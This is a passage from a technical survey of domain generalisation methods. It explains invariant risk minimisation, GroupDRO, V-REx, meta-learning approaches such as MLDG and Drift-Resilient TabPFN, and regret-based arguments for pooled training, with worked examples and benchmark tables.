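Penalising the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each domain fails in the small example. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and training should shrink $c$ to zero. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier's weight on the second feature grows to compensate. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero and drops to zero only at exactly $c = 0$, so gradient descent would move $c$ away from the right answer.

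Arjovsky and colleagues made two changes. They fixed the classifier, because halving the features and doubling the classifier's weights leaves every prediction as it was, so there is no need to train both. For linear predictors they proved that the fixed classifier can be as simple as the number 1, in which case $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. They also replaced the distance with a gradient. The result is the objective known as IRMv1:

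$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \kappa \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy, and $\kappa = 0$ gives pooled training with equal weight on each domain.

The gradient measures how the risk in one domain changes as all the network's outputs are multiplied by a number $w$. For the usual losses, the risk is a convex function of $w$, so it is lowest where the gradient is zero. A zero gradient at $w = 1$ therefore means that no rescaling of the outputs would reduce the risk in that domain. If this holds in every domain, $w = 1$ is the best choice in all of them, which is the constraint in the IRM problem when the only classifiers allowed are scalars.

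Suppose colour matches the label in 90 per cent of cases in one domain and 80 per cent in another, and shape matches it in 75 per cent of cases in both. If label, colour and shape each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is squared error, the slope at $w = 1$ is $2(\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y])$.

| Predictor $\Phi$ | Risk in the two domains | Slope in the two domains | Sum of squared slopes |
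|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.37 and 0.65 | −0.14 and +0.14 | 0.0392 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The first row is the best colour-only predictor on the pooled data. Scaling its outputs up would reduce its error in the first domain, and scaling them down would reduce its error in the second. The two slopes cancel when added, so pooled training leaves the scale unchanged, but the squared slopes do not cancel. When $\kappa$ is above about 12, the shape predictor has the lower total despite its larger training error. Of all the weighted sums of colour and shape, only 0.5 × shape and the useless constant 0 have no penalty.

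*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) solves this two-cue problem exactly and confirms that the scalar version finds the same predictor as full IRM. That paper and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) also construct other problems in which IRM can fail.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee. Suppose that $Y$ depends linearly on some hidden stable variables, that the inputs are a linear mixture of these and of unstable ones, and that the stable ones can be recovered from the inputs. If there are $d$ inputs, the representation keeps $r$ independent directions, and the number of training domains exceeds

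$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

then a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains. The domains also have to differ enough from one another (two random halves of one data set would count as a single domain). With ten inputs and $r = 5$, the formula gives 7, so eight domains are needed. With $r = 1$ it gives 19. This is a much stronger result than the guarantee for mixtures that supports alignment, since the new domain can lie far outside the range of the old ones. On the other hand, it needs more domains than most temporal data sets have periods, and there is no corresponding proof for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call the theorem pessimistic, because the number of domains it requires grows with the size of the representation. In their experiments, two domains were often enough.

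### Coloured MNIST

The best-known of those experiments applies the colour-and-shape problem to images. Arjovsky and colleagues took the handwritten digits of MNIST and built three domains, two for training and one for testing:

1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped each label with probability 0.25, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75 per cent of the time.
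3. They drew a colour code equal to the final label and flipped it with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. They coloured the digit red if the code was 1 and green if it was 0.

Colour therefore matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training set, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test set. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs for the trained models.

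| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant predictor (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50 | 50 |

Compared with the pooled model, IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower on the training domains and 49.8 points higher on the test domain, where the pooled model did far worse than guessing. IRM's only evidence that colour was the unreliable cue was the change in colour's reliability between the two training domains. Even so, its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given images without colour. Kamath and colleagues' exact solution shows the same pattern. In the reversed domain, the pooled predictor's loss, measured as half the squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor and 0.5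 for one that always outputs zero.

This demonstration is impressive, but it uses data designed so that one cue is perfectly stable and the other reverses, which favours the method. Class-conditional alignment could in principle solve the task equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every domain. Choosing settings by accuracy on held-out training data would favour the pooled model by a wide margin.

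In a second experiment, on simulated numerical data, IRM estimated the weights of the causal variables more accurately than pooled training, usually by orders of magnitude. Researchers still build on IRM. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies it to the editing of models that handle both text and images. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) adds an IRM-style penalty to a model that generates data for hypothetical interventions, and its error bound includes a term for the error added by enforcing stability.

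### A cue that fades

A small change to Coloured MNIST adds a time dimension. Suppose the two labels are equally common in every period. Cue A agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in every period. Cue B, which is independent of A given the label, agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time in period 1, and this rate falls by five percentage points each period. Three learners have data from the first three periods.

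- The pooled model follows B whenever the cues conflict, because B was right 90 per cent of the time on average.
- The invariant model follows A, the only cue whose link to the label has not changed.
- The forecaster knows the trend and uses whichever cue will be more reliable. Once B is wrong more often than right, it can also use B in reverse.

| Period | B agrees with the label | Pooled | Invariant | Forecaster |
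|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 14 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| 16, if the trend continues | 20 | 20 | 75 | 80 |
| 16, if B recovers | 90 | 90 | 75 | 10 |

For a model that will be replaced after one period, invariance is a mistake because it lowers accuracy by five points. The pooled and invariant models tie in period 5, and from then on the pooled model gets steadily worse. The forecaster does at least as well as both for as long as the trend lasts. By period 14 it could be right 70 per cent of the time by reversing B, but A is still more accurate. In period 16 it predicts that B will be right only 20 per cent of the time, so it reverses B, for an expected accuracy of 80 per cent. If B has returned to 90 per cent, the forecaster is right only 10 per cent of the time.

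The forecaster had reason to expect the trend to continue, since it had held for fifteen periods. Compared with trusting A, reversing B gains five points if the trend continues and loses 65 if B recovers. If these are the only two possibilities, reversing B does better on average only when the trend is more than about 93 per cent likely to continue. A forecaster who is less certain than that should follow A too, so the two positions are less opposed than they first appear.

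### When the worst case favours invariance

We can say exactly when worst-case reasoning favours A in this example. Let $q$ be the share of cases in the new period in which B agrees with the label.

1. For any fixed way of combining the two cues, accuracy plotted against $q$ is a straight line.
2. If $q$ is between 25 and 75 per cent, no combination can be right more than 75 per cent of the time, because B is no more reliable than A even in reverse.
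3. Suppose the possible values of $q$ include one in that range, or values on both sides of it. A straight line can't be above 75 at both ends and at or below 75 in between. So every predictor has a possible future in which it scores 75 or less.
4. Following A scores 75 in all of them, and no predictor has a better worst case.

If $q$ is certain to stay above 75 per cent, even the most cautious learner should follow B instead of A. The argument for invariance therefore holds only if B could lose most of its predictive value in the future. It also requires A to stay at 75 per cent, which the first three periods suggest but cannot guarantee. If A's link to the label broke in period 16, the invariant model would have no other cue to use.

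Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a more general result. If the distribution of the label given some subset of the inputs is the same in all domains, including the unseen one, then predicting from that subset is optimal in an adversarial setting without data from the target domain. They also give examples in which the training domains are diverse enough for this predictor to beat pooled training on average, so the argument for invariance does not depend only on worst-case performance.

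Several subsets of features may be stable. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) estimates the worst-case risk of the predictor based on each subset and picks the subset with the lowest risk. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) splits a linear relation between inputs and label into a part that is constant over time and a part that changes, and keeps both. The split can help with prediction when there are no data from the new period or only a small amount.

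### GroupDRO and V-REx

Two related methods compare the risks $R_e$ of the training domains, not their features. The network can learn any features that bring those risks to the desired pattern.

*GroupDRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) applies the worst-case objective only to the training domains, minimising the highest risk among them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on groups within a single data set. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the photographs usually show waterbirds in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A pooled model classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. They ran similar tests on hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and on whether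 one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group.

| Data set | Pooled, standard training | GroupDRO, standard training | Pooled, stopped early | GroupDRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, GroupDRO helped on only one of the three data sets. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little loss to reduce in the worst one. Stopping training early prevents this perfect fit. GroupDRO then greatly improves accuracy on the worst group, while average accuracy falls by less than three points compared with pooled training stopped at the same stage.

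But all of these test groups also appear in the training data, so the gains do not show that GroupDRO can handle a new domain. It would fail in the fading-cue example. Even in period 3, the worst training period for B, B is right 85 per cent of the time, so GroupDRO would follow B just as the pooled model does. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that GroupDRO's accuracy on Coloured MNIST was 88.9 per cent in training and 22.3 per cent in the test domain.

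The same paper introduces *V-REx* (variance risk extrapolation), which penalises differences between the risks:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R_e(f) + \kappa \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_e(f)\}\big)$$

In the fading-cue example, B's error rates in the three training periods are 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and A's is 25 per cent in each. B has the lower sum, 0.30 against 0.75, but the variance of its error rates is about 0.0017, while A's is zero. When $\kappa$ is above 270, V-REx selects A, because its error rate does not change, even though it is higher than B's in every training period.

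"Extrapolation" in the name refers to a worst-case version of the method, which gives some domains negative weight. For example, twice B's error in period 3 minus its error in period 1 is $2 \times 15 - 5 = 25$ per cent, which is B's error in period 5 if the trend continues. Larger weights correspond to later periods, and reversing the weights corresponds to a trend that runs backwards. If the errors are equal in all training domains, every such extrapolation gives the same number. V-REx can therefore protect against a trend in either direction without forecasting which, provided that the future differs from the past in the same ways as past domains differed from one another.

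On Coloured MNIST, V-REx scored 71.5 per cent in training and 68.7 in the test domain, slightly above IRM, although according to the paper some results in this comparison came from tuning on the test set. V-REx also did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours also changed between domains, but it was hard to tune. Under strong imbalance, it beat guessing in only 2.0 to 23.7 per cent of random-search trials, depending on the kind of imbalance, and IRM never did.

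Equal risks are the wrong goal when some domains are noisier than others. If a hospital kept careless records for one year, no model can predict that year well, and V-REx can equalise the errors only by predicting the other years badly too. IRM does not have this problem, because the best classifier can be the same in a noisy domain and a clean one. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) also judged the theory behind V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty in *Risk Variance Penalization*.

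When settings were chosen on held-out data from the training domains, with no help from the target, the advantage over pooled training largely disappeared. The V-REx paper gives these accuracies on four data sets from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of benchmarks:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
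| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

DomainBed sets up Coloured MNIST differently, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the three methods score within 0.3 points of one another on the task that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to separate them.

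## Rehearsing the shift to a new domain by meta-learning

Domain alignment and IRM each specify a property that the representation should have. Another approach instead makes training resemble the situation the model will face. At each step, the learner trains on some of the past domains and checks whether what helped there also helps on the others, which it treats as new. This is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, because the objective measures how well the model performs after a training step as well as before it.

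Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced the best-known version, MLDG (meta-learning domain generalisation). One iteration goes as follows:

1. Split the training domains at random into a pretend-training set and a pretend-test set.
2. Compute the loss $F(\theta)$ on the pretend-training domains, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network.
3. Take a trial step that lowers this loss, to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
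4. Compute the loss $G(\theta')$ on the pretend-test domains.
5. Return to $\theta$ and adjust it to lower both losses together.

The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\beta$ the weight of the pretend test. With yearbook portraits, one iteration might take its trial step on the 1930s, 1940s and 1960s and test it on the 1950s. The split changes from one iteration to the next, so every decade gets its turn as the new one. After training, the operator uses $\theta$ in the real new domain without any further steps.

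### Agreement between gradients

The objective is easier to interpret when $\alpha$ is small. A first-order Taylor expansion of $G$ around $\theta$ then gives

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms are the pooled training loss with a weight on the pretend-test domains. The dot product in the last term is positive when a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, and negative when it raises the other. Pooled training lacks this term, so it can reduce the total loss by improving an easy domain at the expense of a harder one.

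MLDG relates to invariance because it looks for updates that work for every domain, on the theory that they will also work for the next one. According to *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), ordinary meta-learning matches gradients within a task, whereas meta-learning for domain generalisation matches them between domains.

Gradient agreement is a weaker form of invariance than IRM's. In the IRM example, colour matches the label in 90 per cent of cases in one domain and 80 per cent in the other. If the prediction is $c$ times the colour and the loss is squared error, the two gradients with respect to $c$ are $2(c-0.8)$ and $2(c-0.6)$. They have the same sign for every $c$ below 0.6, so training in both domains increases the reliance on colour, and they conflict only between 0.6 and 0.8. IRM penalises every non-zero $c$. Gradient agreement therefore discourages reliance on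 a cue that helps in one training domain and hurts in another, but it does little against a cue that helps in every domain by different amounts, as a slowly fading cue does.

The dot product grows with the length of the gradients as well as their agreement, so Li and colleagues tried a variant that uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Another variant penalises the squared length of the pretend-test gradient after the trial step, much as IRMv1 penalises a gradient in every domain.

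Minimising the objective exactly takes a lot of computation, because $\theta'$ already contains a gradient and differentiating it requires second derivatives. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026), which builds on MLDG to detect faked speech, describes the usual shortcut of treating the direction of the trial step as a constant.

Even with rehearsal, the new domain still needs to resemble the old ones. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, whose training loop follows MLDG, gives a bound similar to Albuquerque and colleagues' bound for mixtures. The bound includes a term for the distance between the unseen domain and the mixture, which rehearsal can't lower.

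### MetaReg and S-MLDG

Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, raised two objections to MLDG. Its objective descends from a method called MAML, which prepares a network to adapt to a new task from a few examples, and in domain generalisation there are no such examples. It is also hard to scale to deep networks. Their alternative uses rehearsal to learn a penalty on the weights, and only for the last layers of the network:

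$$R_\phi(\theta) = \sum_i \phi_i\, |\theta_i|$$

In each rehearsal, the learner picks two training domains, $a$ and $b$. Starting from layers trained on $a$, it takes several more steps on $a$ with the penalty, measures the loss on $b$, and adjusts the numbers $\phi_i$ to lower that loss. A positive $\phi_i$ shrinks its weight towards zero, and a negative one makes it grow in magnitude. After learning the penalty, the learner freezes it and trains new last layers on all the training domains together.

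MetaReg averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy on the unseen kind of image in PACS, using an older network called AlexNet. Balaji and colleagues list MLDG at 70.0 per cent and their own pooled training at 69.3. The MLDG paper had reported only 67.2 per cent for pooled training, so the better-trained baseline cuts MLDG's lead from 2.8 points to 0.7. MLDG might also have improved with better training, but a lead that depends this much on the baseline is weak evidence for the method.

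Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, extended the rehearsal to sequences of domains. Their method, S-MLDG, puts the training domains in a random order. It tests on the second domain after a trial step on the first, then on the third after a trial step on the losses so far, and so on through the last domain. With $N$ domains there are $N!$ orders, compared with $N$ ways to hold out a single domain, so five domains give 120 rehearsals instead of 5. The first-order expansion now contains a dot product for every pair of domains.

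A version that needs less computation takes ordinary gradient steps through the shuffled domains one after another, then moves $\theta$ part of the way towards where those steps ended.

Despite the "sequential" in its name, S-MLDG deliberately orders domains at random. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, point out that it still treats the domain index as a category. On data divided by year, it would rehearse going from 1965 back to 1935 as often as the reverse.

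### Two periods of a steady trend

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its losses in two past periods are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$, and drift will move the best value to 5 in the next period. Pooled training minimises the sum of the two past losses, which gives $\theta = 2$.

Now use MLDG with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, and rehearse only from the first period to the second.

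1. The gradient of the first loss is $2(\theta-1)$, so the trial step leads to $\theta' = \theta - 0.2(\theta-1) = 0.8\theta + 0.2$.
2. The second loss at that point is $(0.8\theta + 0.2 - 3)^2 = (0.8\theta - 2.8)^2$.
3. The objective is $(\theta-1)^2 + (0.8\theta-2.8)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $2(\theta-1) + 1.6(0.8\theta-2.8) = 0$, or $3.28\,\theta = 6.48$.
4. The solution is $\theta \approx 1.98$.

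The solution is slightly further from 5 than the pooled one, even though the rehearsal ran forwards in time. Rehearsing from the second period to the first gives the objective $(\theta-3)^2 + (0.8\theta-0.4)^2$ and a solution of about 2.02. Adding the two objectives, as S-MLDG would by averaging over both orders, and minimising the sum gives $6.56\,\theta = 13.12$, so $\theta = 2$ exactly.

Swapping the two periods changes little because the dot product $\nabla F\cdot\nabla G$ in the expansion is the same whichever comes first. With $\beta = 1$, the MLDG objective is therefore symmetric in time to first order. The small displacement to 1.98 comes from the next term, $\alpha^2(\nabla F)^2 = 0.04(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls the solution towards the earlier period. The usual shortcut drops part of the derivative and gives 2.11 instead, but neither displacement is a forecast of future drift.

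Other settings don't fix this. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution never exceeds 2, whatever the size of the trial step. A very large $\beta$ pushes $\theta$ beyond both past optima, to 3.5, because a trial step from 3.5 towards 1 lands on 3. But the size of that overshoot depends on $\alpha$, so a different $\alpha$ would give a different "forecast" from the same data.

In the next period, the pooled answer has a loss of 9 and forward rehearsal has a loss of about 9.15, while keeping the best parameter for the latest period, $\theta = 3$, has a loss of 4. Rehearsing past shifts does not by itself make the parameter continue a trend, because MLDG returns a single $\theta$ for all domains, and the best compromise between two points on a line usually lies between them.

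### Rehearsing forwards, with time as an input

The natural fix is to let the model change with time and to rehearse only shifts from earlier periods to later ones. In the example, the parameter becomes $\theta(t) = a + bt$. The first period requires $a + b = 1$ and the second requires $a + 2b = 3$, so $b = 2$ and $a = -1$. This gives $\theta(3) = 5$, the correct value for the third period.

The result here came entirely from the time input, since pooled training of the same model gives the same line. Forward rehearsal becomes useful when it is unclear how the trend continues. Suppose the best values in three past periods were 1, 3 and 4. A rehearsal that predicts the third value by repeating the first step gives 5, which is one too high. A model with a parameter for how much of each step carries over can learn from this error that about half does, and would predict 4.5 for the fourth period.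 A straight line fitted to all three periods predicts 5.67.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, built a method on forward rehearsals. It always goes from one period to the one after it:

1. Pick two consecutive periods, $i$ and $i+1$.
2. Pass labelled examples from period $i$ through one network and average the resulting features for each class.
3. Pass examples from period $i+1$ through a second network and assign each to the class with the nearest average.
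4. Adjust both networks to reduce the errors.

At test time, the averages come from the last observed period and the inputs come from the future. Because the two networks differ, they can compensate for the shift. If a class's centre moved from 1 to 3, the first network can learn to add 2, so it next maps the centre at 3 to 5. The method needs no date because it always predicts one step ahead.

Wang and colleagues also say what has to hold for this to work. Suppose a fixed map turns each period into an imitation of the next. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference between imitation and reality over the past transitions, and let $\delta$ limit how much that difference varies from one period to another, including the future one. For any classifier $h$,

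$$R_{T+1}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{imitation}}(h) + \frac{B}{\sqrt 2}\Big(\sqrt{\bar d} + \sqrt{\delta}\Big)$$

where $B$ is the range of the loss and the difference is a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Fast drift is harmless in this bound if it is regular. They illustrate the idea with number sequences: after 100, 202 and 301 one expects roughly 400, but −20, 1300 and 4 suggest nothing. Nobody can observe $\delta$ in advance, so the bound replaces the assumption that something stays the same with the assumption that the way things change stays the same.

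When digits were rotated 15 degrees further in each domain, standard domain generalisation methods did worst at the two ends of the range. Wang and colleagues' method did better there, and its advantage grew with distance. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) uses a related rehearsal to train a network that converts current data into data resembling the next period's, then trains the classifier on the converted data.

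$T$ periods contain only $T-1$ consecutive pairs, which gives the model very little to practise on. One solution is to use many series at once. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) do this in *TMAML*, which forecasts sales and electricity use for new products and customers with little or no history. Each rehearsal adapts the model on part of another series and tests it on the window that follows.

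In 16 comparisons, across three data sets and different lengths of history, TMAML had a significantly lower loss than ordinary training of the same network 11 times and a higher one once. Against a naive forecast that just repeats the spread of past values, it won twice, lost four times and tied ten times. Most of these comparisons also involve feedback, since the model adapts on the new series' own history. When there is no history, the adaptation step disappears and with it the rehearsal, yet TMAML still beat ordinary training on all three data sets. Some of its advantage must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from batches that draw each example from a different series. (Where feedback keeps arriving, a learner can even rehearse predicting the next gradient.)

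Synthetic data can provide more shifts to train on. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a network on about 30 million synthetic tables. A random causal model generates each table, computing every variable from its causes plus noise, and a second random model changes the strength of some of those causal links over time. The training procedure splits each table at some date, and the network learns to predict the labels after the split from the labelled rows before it, with the date of every row as an input. Given a real table it has never seen, the trained network can then predict the labels of later rows in a single pass, without further training.

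They tested it on 8 synthetic and 10 real data sets. For later periods, the table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. CatBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

| Method | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost without dates | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost with dates | 0.730 | 0.796 |
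| Strongest competitor | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |

By this measure, the gain is large on synthetic drift but within the margin of error on real data. Accuracy on the real data still rose from 71.2 to 73.6 per cent, and the predicted probabilities were more reliable. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real data partly to weaker shifts and partly to real shifts being more complicated and harder to extrapolate.

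Bai and colleagues call it problematic to give a model time as one more feature, because this ignores how the other features depend on time. Their own method instead generates the model's parameters for the next period. In the two CatBoost rows, a date column helped a great deal on synthetic data but hardly at all on real data. Helli and colleagues likewise found that a special encoding of the date added little, and that most of their gain came from the synthetic drift used in training.

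That makes the choice of synthetic drift the main assumption. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a wider mixture of synthetic tables for training such networks. Some tables change abruptly or gradually at random dates, and in others a column predicts the label well in the labelled rows and then becomes useless or reverses. The first kind trains a network to adjust for drift, and the second trains it to rely less on columns whose link to the label may not last, which is also the aim of IRM. The balance between the two depends on how often each kind occurs in training, which users of the finished network cannot easily check. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that the assumptions of Drift-Resilient TabPFN are implicit, and that nobody can inspect or edit them for a particular feature.

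## The case for pooling all the data

All the methods so far add something to pooled training, such as a penalty, rehearsal or synthetic drift, and each addition rests on an assumption about how domains differ. Sceptics argue that, without further assumptions about the next domain, nothing reliably does better than minimising the average error on all past data. Pooled training is also convenient because it doesn't require dividing the data into periods or choosing the weight of an invariance penalty.

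### The one-round game

The theoretical case for pooling comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Their one-round game is the worst-case objective, and their first proposition, mentioned earlier, is that letting the adversary mix the training domains does not change that objective.

Their second proposition covers the kind of extrapolation behind V-REx. The weights on the training domains still add up to 1, but each may go down to $-\alpha$. The adversary does best by giving every domain the lowest weight and putting all the rest on the worst one. With $E$ training domains, the highest risk is then

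$$(1+E\alpha)\,\max_e R_e(f) \;-\; \alpha \sum_e R_e(f)$$

Suppose the risks in two domains are 0.1 and 0.3, and $\alpha = 1$. The adversary gives the first domain a weight of $-1$ and the second a weight of $2$, so the weighted sum is $-0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5$. The formula gives the same value, $3 \times 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.5$.

The adversary still has only one option per training domain, but the value of $\alpha$ can change which predictor is best. A second predictor with a risk of 0.35 in both domains has a worst case of 0.35 for any $\alpha$. The first predictor's worst case is $0.3 + 0.2\alpha$, which is higher once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25. Pooled training selects the first predictor whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the one-round game does not justify pooling in general.

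### The repeated game

The argument for pooling comes from playing many rounds. In round $t$:

1. The learner chooses parameters $\theta_t$.
2. The adversary chooses a mixture of some fixed domains as the new domain.
3. The learner incurs $L_t(\theta_t)$, the expected loss on the new domain, and sees which domain it was.

After $T$ rounds, the learner's *regret* is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_t) \;-\; \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta)$$

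The second sum is the loss of the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight. If regret per round shrinks to zero, the learner does as well in the long run as someone who knew the whole sequence in advance but had to use one predictor throughout.

Pooled training in this game means retraining after each round on all domains seen so far, weighted equally. Suppose the adversary alternates between the losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$. The pooled learner starts at $\theta=2$, then sets $\theta$ to the average of the values that minimise each past loss. Its regret is 3.8 after 4 rounds, 4.8 after 10 and 7.1 after 100, so regret per round falls from 0.94 to 0.07.

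Total regret here grows like $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee slower growth, even if the learner knows in advance which domains the adversary can mix. In this sense pooled training is *minimax-optimal*: up to a constant factor, no strategy has a lower worst-case regret. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ limit how sharply the losses curve, and $g$ is the steepest slope that the adversary can force on the learner whatever $\theta$ it picks. In the example $g = 2$ and both curvatures are 2, so the bound is $0.125 \log T$. The number of domains does not appear in it. What matters is how far apart their best parameters are, which makes sense, since similar domains leave the adversary little to exploit.

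### Why extrapolation is harder

Negative weights make the game much harder, because subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another can leave something that isn't a bowl. Take the losses $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \tfrac12\theta^2$, with $\alpha = 1$. Twice the first minus the second is $1.5\,\theta^2 - \theta^4$, which rises at first and then falls without limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this pair to show that an adversary who reacts to each move can defeat every strategy:

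1. If the learner picks $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the adversary plays $1.5\,\theta^2 - \theta^4$, and the learner's loss is at least 0.
2. Otherwise the adversary plays $\theta^2$, and the learner's loss is at least 1.
3. If the adversary gave the second response in at least half the rounds, $\theta = 0$ would have cost nothing, while the learner lost at least ½ per round on average.
4. If the first response was more common, $\theta = 2$ would have had a loss of −10 in those rounds and 4 in the others, which is far better than the learner did.

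Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the learner does.

If a weaker adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$, and no strategy can guarantee slower growth. A noisy variant of pooled training achieves this rate by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the past losses before minimising them. However, it needs a solver for non-convex problems, and any method that keeps regret per round shrinking faces the same computational obstacle. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a method could estimate, to within a factor of two, the size of the largest set of points in any network with no two connected. No fast algorithm can do that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Extrapolation is therefore far harder to compute than interpolation, even though the best achievable regret only rises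 from $\log T$ to $\sqrt{T}$.

### Does drift fit the game?

These theorems assume a convex set of possible parameters and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Linear regression on sufficiently varied data satisfies both assumptions, but a deep network doesn't, because its loss has many separate low points. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) also objects that the game supplies infinite data from each domain.

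Sceptics can answer that real problems are harder than this one, and that a strategy with no better guarantee in the easy game is unlikely to have one in a harder game. This holds if the harder game only gives the adversary more freedom. But an assumption such as "the link between this feature and the label never changes" restricts the adversary, so better guarantees may be possible, as Rosenfeld and colleagues also say.

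The assumption that new domains are reweighted versions of old ones is more doubtful. It fits a hospital whose mix of patients changes. It can also cover some concept shift, such as "neural network attack" moving gradually from one meaning to another, if the adversary's fixed domains include both meanings. But it doesn't cover a hairstyle that appears in none of the fixed domains. Negative weights don't help much there, and they can produce risks, such as −10, that no real period could have. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting might not be an appropriate model of extrapolation to new domains, because pooled training is optimal under it but fails in practice.

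Even where the assumptions hold, minimax regret may be the wrong target for gradual drift. Suppose the loss is again a squared distance, and the best parameter starts at 1 and rises by 2 every round for ten rounds. An adversary who mixes domains with best values 1 and 19 can produce this sequence, apart from a constant added equally to every learner's loss. The table compares the pooled learner with one that always uses the latest round's best value.

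| Sequence | Pooled | Latest value | Best fixed value in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, 10 rounds | 384 | 36 | 330 |
| Alternating 1 and 3, 100 rounds | 107 | 397 | 100 |

Both learners start at 1 in the first row and at 2 in the second. The pooled learner is much safer against alternation but much worse under a trend. Its regret under the trend is only 54 because the best fixed value also does badly. Anyone who believes drift is gradual has a reason to give up some protection against alternation.

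The learner in this game also gets feedback after every round. For a model that faces one unseen period, only a corollary applies. It states that after $t$ domains, one more round adds regret of at least order $1/t$, a rate that pooled training achieves. The theory therefore supports the sceptics' claim only with its qualifier, "without further assumptions".

### DomainBed

The experimental part of the case began with DomainBed in 2020. Papers on domain generalisation were then using different networks, data splits and tuning rules, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed and ran nine methods on seven image data sets under identical conditions. Two of these contain handwritten digits that have been coloured or rotated. The others are PACS, VLCS (four photo collections), OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places) and DomainNet,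 a larger collection of photographs, sketches and other styles.

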